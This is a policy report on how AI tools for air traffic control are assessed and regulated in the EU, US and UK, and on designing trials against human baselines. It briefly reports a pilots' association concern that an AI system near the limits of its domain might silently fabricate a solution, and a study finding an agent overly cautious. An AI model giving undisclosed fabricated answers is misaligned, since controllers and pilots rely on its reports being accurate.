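# Setting standards for AI in air traffic control: trials, human baselines and rulemaking

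## What controllers do, where AI enters, and who makes the rules

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart, in the air and on the ground, and keeps traffic moving in an orderly way. Licensed controllers follow aircraft on radar screens or through the windows of a tower and give pilots instructions by radio. A single organisation, the service provider, usually runs the service across a large area. Examples are NATS in the United Kingdom and the Air Traffic Organization (ATO), part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in the United States.

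Computers have processed radar data for controllers since the 1960s, but people still make the decisions. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a study by NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, found no operational system anywhere that automates a controller's decision-making. Suppliers now offer AI tools that are more closely involved in those decisions, and regulators are writing rules for them. Few of these tools have been in use for years, so regulators will base the rules largely on data from the first trials and deployments. The data must show different things depending on a tool's task and how an error in the tool could affect an aircraft.

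### One flight, from gate to gate

Before an airliner leaves Boston for Chicago, a controller in the Boston tower checks the flight plan filed by the airline's dispatchers, then clears the crew to push back from the gate. Towers usually split their work between a ground controller and a local controller, according to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997). The ground controller decides which taxiways the aircraft uses and who goes first where two routes cross. The local controller manages the runway and must be sure of the spacing between aircraft before clearing one for takeoff. If another aircraft is on final approach, the local controller has only seconds to judge correctly whether the departing one will be off the runway in time.

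Soon after takeoff the flight passes to an approach controller, who works in a windowless radar room and handles departures as well as arrivals. Aero Corner's *The People Watching Every Flight* puts the typical reach of a US tower at about 5 nautical miles and that of an approach facility at 40 to 50 miles, up to roughly 17,000 feet. The approach controller decides on turns, climbs and sequence. The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the rulebook that US controllers share, sets the default order as first come, first served, but gives an aircraft in distress right of way over all others and gives air ambulances priority.

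During the cruise, an en route centre handles the flight. A centre may cover more than 100,000 square miles, and it divides its airspace into sectors. Each sector's controller must keep every pair of aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. These distances are called the separation minima, and a loss of separation occurs when two aircraft meet neither.

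Controllers must plan ahead as well as meet the minimum at each moment. Carvell and colleagues describe how NATS teaches its trainees to control so that aircraft would stay separated even if the controller gave no further instruction. Suppose the Boston flight wants to climb through the level of a crossing aircraft. The controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, which keeps the two separated without another instruction, or turn the other aircraft behind the Boston flight and then let the climb continue. An instructor would mark down a trainee for clearing the climb and planning to resolve the crossing later, even if it never broke the minimum. The controller also agrees with the next sector on where and at what level the flight will cross the boundary. Near Chicago the sequence runs in reverse, from the en route centre to approach and then to the tower.

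The 5-mile and 1,000-foot figures apply to en route airspace. Controllers elsewhere use other forms of separation, including time intervals along a route and visual separation, in which a pilot or controller keeps the other aircraft in sight. Visual separation has no fixed distance to breach, which affects how a trial can count losses of separation.

### Flow management

Other staff, called traffic managers, handle flow management, which means planning routes and departure times minutes to hours ahead so that no part of the airspace is overloaded. If thunderstorms will cut the number of landings Chicago can take at five o'clock, a traffic manager can hold a flight from Boston at its gate at two, which is cheaper and calmer than having it circle over Lake Michigan.

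The FAA lists separation assurance and strategic flow as different services, and it has long set reliability targets based on the effect of losing a service. In a reliability handbook, the FAA (2008) called a service critical if losing it would raise the risk to safe and efficient operations to an unacceptable level, essential if the loss would raise that risk significantly, and routine if the effect would be minor. A critical service must have an availability of 0.99999, which allows about five minutes of outage a year. An essential service must reach 0.999, which allows nearly nine hours, and a routine one 0.99, which allows over three and a half days. Traffic synchronisation, which sequences and spaces aircraft, shares a few critical functions with separation assurance, but the FAA did not consider those few enough to rate it above essential.

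These ratings are a rough guide to danger. They reflect efficiency as well as safety. The FAA raised flight planning to critical because losing it could cripple the flow of traffic even if safety were unaffected. The ratings also measure the effects of an outage, which everyone notices. An AI tool that keeps running but gives bad advice fails in a different way, which availability figures don't measure.

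Flow management is less immediately safety-critical because a controller has time to act between a bad plan and a collision. If too many aircraft arrive in a sector, its controller can slow them, hold them or refuse more, which causes delays. But flow decisions, which determine how much traffic goes where, can still reduce safety over time by straining the controllers who are supposed to catch errors. After a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, the NTSB, the US accident investigator, listed among the contributing factors an unsustainable arrival rate and airline scheduling practices that regularly strained the tower's staff and degraded safety over time.

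### Kinds of AI support, and the error nobody notices

A controller who spots an error by an AI tool loses some time and some trust in the tool. Errors that go unnoticed are harder to deal with, and they differ a good deal from task to task.

**Speech recognition** software turns the radio exchange into text. It can enter a cleared level into the controller's display, or compare the pilot's readback with the instruction and flag a mismatch. If it records 330 when the controller said 320, every other tool that uses the cleared level will work from the wrong one. If it misses a faulty readback, the pilot flies to the wrong level, and the controller may no longer be checking readbacks by ear. Losing even a few words can contribute to an accident. General Aviation News (2026) reported that blocked transmissions kept critical instructions from being fully received in the Washington collision,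 which did not involve speech software.

In a camera-based tower, controllers watch the airport on a wall of screens instead of through windows, sometimes from hundreds of miles away. AI can label and track aircraft on screen and warn of a vehicle on the runway. Missing a vehicle is about the worst silent error on this list, because the controller may clear an aircraft to land on an occupied runway, leaving the crew only seconds to see the vehicle.

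**Conflict detection** is the most familiar kind of support. The software projects each aircraft's path and marks pairs that may come too close. When it misses a pair, the safeguard is the controller's own scan of the traffic, which becomes less dependable if the controller has learned from months of reliable alerts to wait for them. The next safeguard is the collision-avoidance equipment on board, which has limits too. In the Washington accident, the jet's system worked as designed but gave no instruction to climb or descend because it does not issue them at low altitude, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

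A tool that suggests resolutions not only predicts that two aircraft will conflict but also proposes an instruction, such as turning one of them left twenty degrees. The nearest to an operational example is ARGOS, which EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, is developing at its Maastricht centre. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system that would show the controller the conflict-free options, propose the best ones, and carry some out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic. Carvell and colleagues note that it is not yet in operation and that it uses hand-built rules of thumb rather than modern AI. A bad suggestion might solve the conflict on the screen but create another with an aircraft that climbs more slowly than predicted. If the controller accepts it, the error goes out over the radio as an ordinary instruction. If the system carries it out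 alone, the controller doesn't get even a brief look at it first.

**Route and schedule advice** is the AI form of flow management. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA extended one such tool, SMART, to all 22 of its en route centres this autumn. A silent error in such advice sends too many flights through one sector or delays flights unnecessarily. Controllers remain responsible for separation, so the harm appears as extra workload, wasted fuel and lost time, spread over many people and hard to trace to any one recommendation. If a trial counted only losses of separation, evaluators could miss a poor flow tool's faults even after months.

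### Who makes the rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, is at the top of the rulemaking hierarchy. It sets Standards for states but does not license controllers or inspect radar rooms. A state may depart from a Standard, but under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded ICAO, it must notify ICAO immediately if its own rules or practices differ, as ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* explains. This duty does not apply to Recommended Practices. It also does not apply to ICAO's more detailed procedures for air traffic management, which its Council approves and recommends to states, although ICAO does require states to publish significant differences from them.

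The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's rules, and the European Commission adopts the binding ones. National authorities do much of the daily oversight of service providers. EASA is developing a proposal on AI trustworthiness, and its effect will depend largely on which requirements become binding.

The UK's regulator is the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which is separate from NATS. UK Regulation 2015/340 contains the legal requirements for training controllers. A CAA document called CAP 794 groups them by type of control and adds detail, and NATS maps them onto the exercises and exams in its trainee course. AI does not yet have a complete chain like this from law to practice. The CAA plans to spend 2026/27 mapping where the sector uses AI and looking for gaps and overlaps in the existing rules.

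### The FAA as regulator, provider and buyer

In the United States, a single agency, the FAA, does more of these jobs. It writes and enforces the safety rules, runs the service through the ATO, and buys the equipment. SMART comes from a 12-year, $875 million contract that, according to Ryan, went to the company Air Space Intelligence in June 2026.

The FAA set up an internal overseer in 2004, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service (AOV), to keep the regulator and the provider apart. The FAA's governing order, *Air Traffic Safety Oversight* (2024), places AOV in a different line of business from the ATO and has AOV's director report to both the head of aviation safety and the FAA Administrator. Any change to separation standards, and any control that the ATO proposes for a high-risk hazard, needs AOV's approval in advance. AOV can also direct the ATO to stop a procedure that creates a significant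 unsafe condition.

The ATO may accept medium and low risks itself, but it still has to assess a new system before putting it into service and plan how to monitor it in operation. It must also tell AOV about planned risk panels, which AOV may observe. The amount of independent approval an AI tool needs beforehand therefore depends largely on a risk rating that the provider assigns. A flow tool is a natural candidate for the lower ratings because controllers stand between it and the aircraft.

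Under a reorganisation that the FAA (2026) announced in January, a new Airspace Modernization Office plans and engineers the future system, the ATO continues to run the service, and a separate organisation takes over safety oversight and certification. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), dated July, still lists AOV as the ATO's independent overseer.

Critics think that separating the regulator from the operator within the FAA is not enough. The Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict*, from a think tank that campaigns on the issue, counts 70 countries with self-supporting providers under arm's-length regulation. The comparison does not show that those countries require better evidence, but it does point to a real weakness in the FAA's structure. The Administrator to whom AOV reports must also deliver the new air traffic system.

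### From law to industry standard

Aviation rules come in layers, and the lower layers bind less while containing more of the practical detail. In Europe they look like this:

| Layer | Who adopts it | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law (the EU's Basic Regulation) | European Parliament and Council | Everyone in its scope, in full |
| Regulation (implementing rules) | European Commission | Everyone in its scope |
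| Acceptable means of compliance | EASA | Authorities, which must recognise those who follow it; providers may choose another way |
| Industry standard | Technical bodies such as EUROCAE and, in the US, RTCA | Nobody, until a contract or a regulator's text calls for it |

The means of compliance in the third row have more influence than their status suggests. A means of compliance is a way of meeting a rule that the regulator has said it will accept. According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. A provider that prefers another method loses that presumption, has to prove that its method satisfies the rule, and needs its authority's approval before using it. For example, a rule might require that controllers be able to carry on safely when an AI tool fails, and the accepted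 means might specify a set of simulator exercises. A provider with a different and perhaps better test would first have to prove that the test satisfies the rule, so most providers will run the exercises.

The American hierarchy of rules also starts with statute and federal regulations, but the ATO works mainly under FAA orders, which are the agency's instructions to its own staff. These orders and the safety manual beneath them bind the ATO, while AOV's circulars provide information that the ATO may use. The FAA can generally amend an order without the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires. For an AI tool that the ATO buys and operates itself, the FAA can therefore change many of the evidence requirements without giving outsiders a formal say.

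## What the rules require of an AI tool today

The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no binding rules written specifically for AI in air traffic control. Applicants have to satisfy older law, which covers any change to how a control service works and, in the EU, the ground equipment that supports it. Most of the requirements aviation regulators have drafted for AI itself are still proposals or guidance.

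### The European safety assessment

Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which is law across the EU, requires a service provider to assess the safety of any change to its "functional system", meaning the people, procedures and equipment that deliver the service. For an AI adviser, the assessment must therefore cover the controllers who will use it as well as the software, its effects on the rest of the system, the move into service, and planned degraded modes, such as what controllers do when the tool fails during a busy hour.

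The provider must then make a complete, documented and valid argument that the change meets its safety criteria and will continue to meet them. The provider chooses the criteria, but each must be a quantitative level of risk or another measure related to risk, and meeting them must predict that the system will be as safe after the change as before. Alternatively, the provider can argue that a later improvement will offset a temporary reduction in safety, or that a permanent reduction brings other benefits. The comparison with the existing service is the closest European law comes to a performance standard for an AI tool, and it gives legal weight to measurements of how well controllers perform without such a tool.

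The provider notifies its national authority of the change, and the authority decides whether to review the argument based on how complex or unfamiliar it is and how severe the consequences of the change could be. A first machine-learning adviser would rate high on both. If the authority does review the argument, the provider must wait for approval before putting the change into service. An organisation that provides flow management but no control service only has to show that its service will behave as specified.

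### Approving the equipment

A second layer of law covers the product. As EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) explains, Regulation 2023/1768 deals with the certification and declaration of air traffic equipment, and Regulation 2023/1769 with approving the organisations that design or produce it. Equipment can take one of three routes:

- EASA itself certifies equipment that controllers use to talk to pilots, to separate aircraft or to prevent collisions.
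- An approved design organisation declares that other communication, navigation and surveillance equipment complies.
- For most of the rest, including flow management tools, a statement of compliance from the provider or an approved organisation is enough.

A conflict-resolution adviser would probably need EASA's certificate because its purpose is to help keep aircraft apart, whereas a tool that proposes departure times would not. The regime is new. EASA drew on its experience of issuing the first organisation approvals when it drafted NPA 2025-06, and its list of proposals, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, includes a December 2025 update to the technical specifications for all three routes.

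### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI in Chapter III, Section 2. They cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. For controller tools, these requirements take effect through aviation rules rather than directly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) anticipated this while the Act was still a draft, and named air traffic management, airworthiness and unmanned aircraft as the areas affected.

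Article 108 is law, but the duty it creates falls on the rulemakers. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. The maker of a resolution adviser would not have to do anything on either date unless aviation regulations had been amended to require it.

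### EASA's proposal of November 2025

EASA published its draft response to the Act, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It consists of detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness", with means of compliance and guidance, and would apply across aviation. Under the *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, EASA first develops this generic framework and then adapts the rules for each domain. Its list of regulations to amend includes 2017/373, 2023/1768, 2023/1769 and the one on controller licensing. The specifications will not apply to air traffic tools until EASA and the Commission complete the second step.

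An applicant would first need to establish how much authority the tool has. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The examples in the right-hand column below are illustrations, not EASA's classifications.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Software that sorts recorded traffic data |
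| 1 | Supports a person in taking in information (1A) or in deciding (1B) | Speech transcription (1A), a resolution adviser (1B) |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that sends a resolution to the aircraft while the controller supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A quiet night sector with a controller on call |

NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2 and, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), applies only to data-driven AI. ARGOS, the Maastricht system that would propose resolutions and sometimes carry them out, uses hand-built rules. It therefore seems to fall outside the proposal, although it could take over more of the controller's work than most machine-learning tools now on offer.

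EASA has begun to cover the missing techniques in its concept paper, a guidance document with no legal force. EASA (2026) released the proposed third issue in June for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. Researchers often train conflict-resolution agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator.

How much an applicant has to prove would depend on the tool's level of authority and on the effect on safety if it goes wrong. Regulators already use the effect on safety to scale the assurance of conventional software. A Level 1 conflict detector could therefore need stronger evidence than a Level 2 tool that reshuffles gate holds. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press account of the proposal, EASA said it would also initially limit how critical a function AI may perform at all. Where EASA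 sets that limit matters a lot for air traffic control, because separation is among the most critical functions on the ground.

The line between Levels 1 and 2 depends on who acts, but it may be less clear in practice because a controller who accepts almost every suggestion may contribute little more than a click. EASA's 2026 paper has a more practical test for a related case, the AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool must be qualified if people rely on its output without a full, independent check, but may not need to be if someone makes that check. By that test, a controller with ten seconds to judge a proposed turn is closer to relying on the tool than to verifying it.

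**Data.** Applicants would have to define the tool's operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it is meant to work, and show that their data represent it. They would also have to trace where the data came from, control their quality, and keep the training, validation and test sets independent. If a developer trained an advisory tool on one half of a stormy afternoon's radar tracks and tested it on the other half, both sets would share the weather, the runway direction and many of the controllers' habits, so the test score would overstate the tool's performance.

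EASA based the rulemaking on the second issue of its concept paper, which gives an idea of how demanding the data requirements could become. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the operational domain, and suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes and checking the data in each. This works for two or three variables, but if a developer describes a pair of aircraft by ten quantities, such as their speeds, levels, climb rates and crossing angle, and splits each into ten ranges, there are ten billion boxes. No archive of radar data could fill more than a tiny fraction of them. Many of the boxes describe situations that never occur, but the applicant would have to argue which ones, and the dangerous combinations are likely to be among the rare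 ones.

**Human oversight.** EASA's 2026 paper states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The person needs a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the tool and recover from its errors. The ethics part of EASA's guidance covers the longer-term effects on staff. Waller's slides from late 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list the risk of de-skilling among the ethics objectives, and conflict resolution and flow management among the uses EASA has in view. Some of the ethics objectives apply only from Level 2. One of them, in EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, is that a system must not foster attachment or manipulate its user.

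**Explanation.** Explanations are meant to help operators understand a system's limitations well enough to step in safely. EASA would match the amount of explanation to the situation. A controller may have time only for a highlighted aircraft and a predicted miss distance, while an investigator needs the inputs, the software version and the alternatives the tool rejected.

**Monitoring.** Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. EASA would not allow a safety-related system to keep learning while in use. Developers would retrain it offline and introduce each new version as a controlled change, which a service provider would also have to notify under Regulation 2017/373 as a change to its functional system. A supplier used to weekly updates would find this slow, but it would prevent the model from adapting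 itself after a trial and so differing from the version that controllers tested.

### The reception, and the missing second proposal

EASA first opened the consultation for three months and closed it in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had yet to respond to the comments or issue the second proposal, which was due in 2026. That proposal matters most for air traffic control because it would determine which of the specifications apply to service providers and their equipment.

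Public reactions so far come largely from pilots and the training industry. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against any framework that could be read as granting AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings, and it named air traffic control among the areas where AI should meet the same standards as any other system. The ECA and the international pilots' federation (IFALPA) take the same position in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). Taken literally, this is an objection to all Level 2 systems, which act automatically while a person watches. EASA could respond by narrowing what such systems may do or by refusing to approve them for critical functions, which its initial limit on criticality already does in part.

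The ECA also worries that an AI system at the edge of its operational domain might stop answering or make up a solution without telling the user. It also demands that operational data from pilots be used only for the system originally certified, and only with the pilots' collective consent. Controllers could make the same demand about recordings of their voices and decisions, which a developer needs to train an AI adviser.

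The regulatory team at CAE, a training and simulation company, was more positive. It described the proposal as a way to make sure that AI meets suitable safety expectations by design. But CAE is not neutral. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists it in the group that helped to draft the text, together with Amazon, Thales, Boeing and the FAA.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems before 2035, and advised training schools to concentrate on Level 1. If that forecast holds, most of the AI tools that reach European controllers in the next few years will be advisory.

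### The FAA's roadmap, and what came after

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is still the agency's best-known statement on the subject, but it is not binding and has little direct bearing on air traffic control. The FAA wrote it for AI in aircraft and related in-flight systems, after an advisory committee asked in 2022 for clearer direction on airborne uses.

The problem it identifies does apply to ground systems. Conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, but the designer of a machine-learning system can't, because the system learned its task from data. The FAA responded by keeping existing safety requirements wherever they work, starting with lower-risk uses, and separating "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which adapts in use. EASA makes the same distinction and rules out learning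 in operation.

EASA describes Level 2 as cooperation or collaboration between humans and AI. The FAA rejected that kind of language, arguing that treating AI as a colleague blurs who is responsible and leads users to expect it to fail as a person would. In the FAA's view, an AI system can do an autopilot's job but can't be a copilot, and its designer remains responsible for its performance. The wording matters for training because a controller who thinks of an AI adviser as a junior colleague may expect it to hesitate or sound unsure when it faces a situation it can't handle, and software might not do either.

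The roadmap was written under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The FAA said at the time that a separate AI strategy would cover its other roles, including service provider. Today, the ATO's safety manual and a new policy from the FAA's parent department govern the tools the FAA buys for its own controllers.

### The ATO's safety manual

The July 2026 manual, which binds the ATO, has no chapter on AI. An AI adviser goes through the same process as a new radar or a redrawn sector boundary.

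A preliminary safety assessment determines how rigorous the analysis needs to be. The team then describes the system, identifies the hazards, analyses and assesses the risk of each, and decides how to treat it. It predicts the risk that will remain once its controls are in place, sets safety performance targets and draws up a monitoring plan. After deployment, the ATO compares the measured risk with the prediction, and the manual covers cases where the prediction was wrong. A companion document adds requirements for programmes going through the FAA's acquisition process, which is where suppliers are most likely to encounter them.

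The process doesn't mention AI, but it still suits AI tools because it requires the ATO to write down a prediction and check it. But the prediction can only be as good as the hazard list it is based on. A panel used to conventional equipment will readily list "tool unavailable" and "display freezes", but it may not think of "tool gives worse advice after the airline changes its fleet".

The FAA writes in the manual that the ATO used to identify risk by checking whether an operation complied with the rules or kept aircraft separated. This missed some kinds of risk, because some operations added risk even though they complied with every rule. The ATO now intends to rely more on data about risk itself. An applicant who offers only a clean record on separation would be giving the ATO the kind of evidence it used to rely on.

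### The Department of Transportation's policy

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued an order on its own use of AI, dated 26 August 2026, although its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026". The order covers all of the department's staff and contractors, including the FAA's, but excludes AI that regulated companies develop or use. It therefore applies to a tool that the FAA buys and runs on its own systems, but not to an airline's dispatch software.

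Staff must have the agency's lawyers review such tools before deployment, list them in a public inventory of AI uses and monitor them. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect areas such as human health and safety or critical infrastructure. The department took this definition from M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards.

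A tool that issued instructions to aircraft would clearly qualify as high-impact. Whether a tool that only suggests instructions to controllers qualifies depends on whether its output is a "principal basis" for what they decide. The FAA could argue that the controller's own judgement is the basis for each instruction and the suggestion is only an aid. That argument weakens as controllers accept a larger share of the suggestions, which a trial would measure.

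The order gives the FAA more independence than other parts of the department. The department's chief AI officer approves new and high-impact uses elsewhere in the department but must delegate approval of the FAA's uses. The FAA also keeps its own procurement rules. An agency can ask the officer to waive compliance for a particular use if it has a compelling business reason and a plan and date for reaching compliance. The order therefore adds paperwork and some public visibility for an AI tool in air traffic control, but little outside judgement of whether the tool is safe.

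The department destroys generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days, so staff must first move anything that counts as a record into a proper archive. If an adviser used a language model to word its suggestions, the trial team would have to arrange this archiving before the first day of the trial, or it would start losing data a week later.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Regulation 2017/373 as domestic law when it left the EU, so NATS has to make the same kind of safety argument for a change as its European neighbours do. The UK did not adopt the EU's later equipment regulations or its AI Act.

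The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) calls its AI policy a *Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation*. The policy centres on a strategy from late 2024, which describes how the CAA plans to regulate but does not yet set requirements for applicants. In a February 2026 letter to ministers, *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation*, the CAA's chair wrote that existing rules, which specify outcomes rather than methods, already apply to AI. The CAA intends to publish initial AI guidance for each of its functions, as appropriate, in early 2027. Meanwhile, developers can use its advisory services and regulatory sandboxes to find out early where the rules don't fit.

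Without British guidance, developers borrow from EASA. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes a safety-style argument for a digital twin of UK en route airspace, a simulation built to mirror real traffic. Its developers used EASA's concept paper for the AI parts because it is detailed and they expected the CAA's guidance to align with it. That expectation is reasonable, but the CAA is also working on shared approaches with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and may not follow EASA on every point.

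### One adviser under two systems

An AI adviser for en route sectors might look twenty minutes ahead, find pairs of aircraft that may come too close, and propose one turn or change of level for each pair. The controller would accept or reject the proposal and give the instruction by radio. The proposals would come from a machine-learning model that does not change after training.

In the EU, the supplier would first need approval as a design organisation and then an EASA certificate for the product. The service provider would assess the whole change, including hazards such as a controller accepting a turn that creates a second conflict. It would also notify its national authority, which would very likely want to review the safety argument. If NPA 2025-07 took effect as drafted, the adviser would count as Level 1B, and the developers would also have to produce the evidence on data, explanation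 and monitoring. For now, EASA and the national authority can use the concept paper as a guide to what to ask.

In the United States, the ATO would run the tool through its own safety process, and the panel's risk ratings would determine whether AOV had to approve anything in advance. The FAA would list the tool in the inventory and decide whether it was high-impact.

| Question | EU | US, for a tool the FAA buys |
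|---|---|---|
| Who argues that the change is safe? | The service provider (law) | The ATO (FAA orders and manual) |
| Who else checks the argument? | The national authority, if it chooses to review (law) | AOV, in advance for high-risk hazards (FAA order) |
| Who approves the product? | EASA, by certificate (law) | The ATO, through the FAA's own acquisition process |
| What is specific to AI? | Concept paper (guidance), NPA 2025-07 (proposed) | Inventory and high-impact rules (department order and White House memorandum) |
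| Who chooses the performance figures? | The provider, in its safety criteria | The ATO, in its targets and monitoring plan |

The two systems are most alike in the last row. The separation minima and the FAA's availability targets are exact figures, but neither limits how often an adviser may be wrong. The minima apply to the resulting distance between aircraft, and the targets apply to outages. Risk ratings don't set such a limit either, because they grade a hazard by its severity and likelihood, whatever its cause.

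Suppose the adviser makes 400 proposals a day across a centre, and one in a thousand would create a new conflict. That comes to 146 bad proposals a year. If controllers catch 95 percent of them, about seven a year go out over the radio. Neither the European nor the American rules tell the applicant whether seven is acceptable, or whether 146 is. They also set no figure for:

- how many real conflicts the adviser may miss
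- how much slower controllers may become at spotting a conflict after months of using it
- how much worse than the human-only baseline, the measured performance of controllers without the tool, a result may be and still count as "as safe as before"
- how many hours of traffic, or how many conflicts, a trial must cover
- how far performance may drift in service before the provider has to switch the tool off

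A single figure for every sector would probably be a mistake, since there is more time to recover from a bad turn over the ocean than from one on the approach to Chicago. But without any figures, the first applicant has to propose its own, and the authority has no earlier case to compare them with.

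## Choosing the task, the human baseline and the measures

Because no rule limits how often an advisory tool may be wrong, a service provider has to make its case by comparing what happens in a sector with the tool to what would have happened there without it. The outcome without the tool is hard to establish because nobody can repeat the same afternoon. A team that doesn't define the comparison before the data are in can usually find one that makes the tool look good.

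Suppose a provider wants to try the conflict-resolution adviser from the earlier example in two neighbouring en route sectors with twenty licensed controllers. Most aircraft in the western sector are in level cruise, while many in the eastern sector are climbing from or descending towards a large airport.

### The claim

The claim "the adviser is safe" is too vague to test. Suppliers often offer figures for the tool alone, such as the share of its proposals that would create a new conflict. A trial team can easily get these by replaying recorded traffic, and a tool that does badly on them shouldn't be given to controllers. But the figures don't measure what controllers do with the proposals. In the earlier example, about seven of the adviser's 146 bad proposals a year got past the controllers. Suppose a new version makes only 73 bad proposals a year, but controllers trust it more and catch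 85 percent of them instead of 95. About eleven would then get through each year, making the service worse even though the tool had improved.

*Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels* (Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) reports both the accuracy of speech software and its effect on the accuracy of radar labels. In a simulator, controllers kept the labels on their radar screens up to date, first by mouse and keyboard and then with the software. The software recognised 92.5 percent of commands and got 2.4 percent wrong. Wrong or missing label entries fell by half when controllers used it. The recognition rates alone couldn't show this improvement, because controllers correct the software's errors and also make mistakes when they type.

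Controllers can also judge a tool by watching it. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while two experimental agents ran a simulated sector. They found one agent too cautious about a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one at 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". At that rate, it takes 25 minutes to close 5 nautical miles. Sessions like this reveal faults early, but they can't show how well controllers would do the job with the tool, because the controllers are only watching.

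For the two-sector trial, a testable claim might be that licensed controllers using the adviser alongside their existing alerts resolve conflicts in these sectors at least as safely as they do with the alerts alone, up to the sectors' normal traffic limits. The claim should also state who sees the advice. Many busy sectors have a radar controller, who talks to the aircraft, and an associate, who plans ahead and coordinates with other sectors. A result from showing the advice on the associate's screen may not hold when it appears on the radar controller's.

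### Existing alerts belong in the baseline

Few en route controllers work without conflict alerts today, so the existing service, which European law uses as the basis for comparison, includes them. If a trial compared the adviser with a controller who had only a radar screen, the adviser's measured benefit would include what the alerts already provide.

Two studies of conflict-resolution advisers reached different results with different baselines. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, 24 participants did simulated control tasks manually and with an adviser that was sometimes wrong. The adviser improved their performance and reduced their workload, even when it was unreliable. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, a study at the FAA's technical centre in Atlantic City, Hah, Willems and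 colleagues (2013) gave controllers software in every condition that detected conflicts and let them try out a solution before using it. Adding an adviser made no detectable difference to workload. The different baselines probably explain part of the gap between the results, but the studies also differed in participants, tasks and training.

The FAA study is the published study most similar to the two-sector trial. Twelve certified controllers worked two high-altitude sectors of the Kansas City centre in pairs, each with a radar controller and an associate. They worked without the adviser, with it on the associate's screen only, and with it on both screens. Each run lasted 50 minutes and used the same traffic with new call signs. The FAA's system flags a sector as too busy at a certain level of traffic, and the traffic rose from a third of that level to one and a half times that level.

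Its baseline was too advanced, the opposite fault to a bare radar screen. It included digital messages to pilots and new on-screen menus that the FAA was planning but controllers did not yet have. Hah and colleagues regretted that their schedule left no room for a "true baseline" close to the workstations then in use. Their results therefore estimate what the adviser would add to a future workstation. This is useful to a planner, but a regulator can't use it to determine what would change if the provider added the adviser to existing workstations.

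JARVIS, a European research project, chose its test conditions well. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight licensed controllers worked with a conflict-detection tool alone, with the tool plus an AI adviser trained on real controllers' decisions, and with the tool plus an adviser based on expert judgement. If both advisers helped equally, the benefit would come from having advice at all, and a provider could choose whichever was easier to certify. The project had released no results when the article appeared.

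In the two-sector trial, the baseline should be the current workstation with its alerts on, and the alert settings should be the same in both conditions. A few unaided exercises are also worth running, because controllers have to cope if the adviser and the alerts fail together. Those results should be used in the argument about degraded modes and shouldn't be the baseline for normal service.

### Whose performance to compare

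Controllers differ so much that the best baseline is usually the same people without the tool. In the FAA study, one radar controller opened the adviser's menus 63 times in an average run and another only five times. If ten controllers used the adviser and ten others didn't, a few people with unusual habits could by themselves produce a difference between the groups. Comparing each controller's results with and without the tool removes that problem but introduces another, because people change between the first session and the second.

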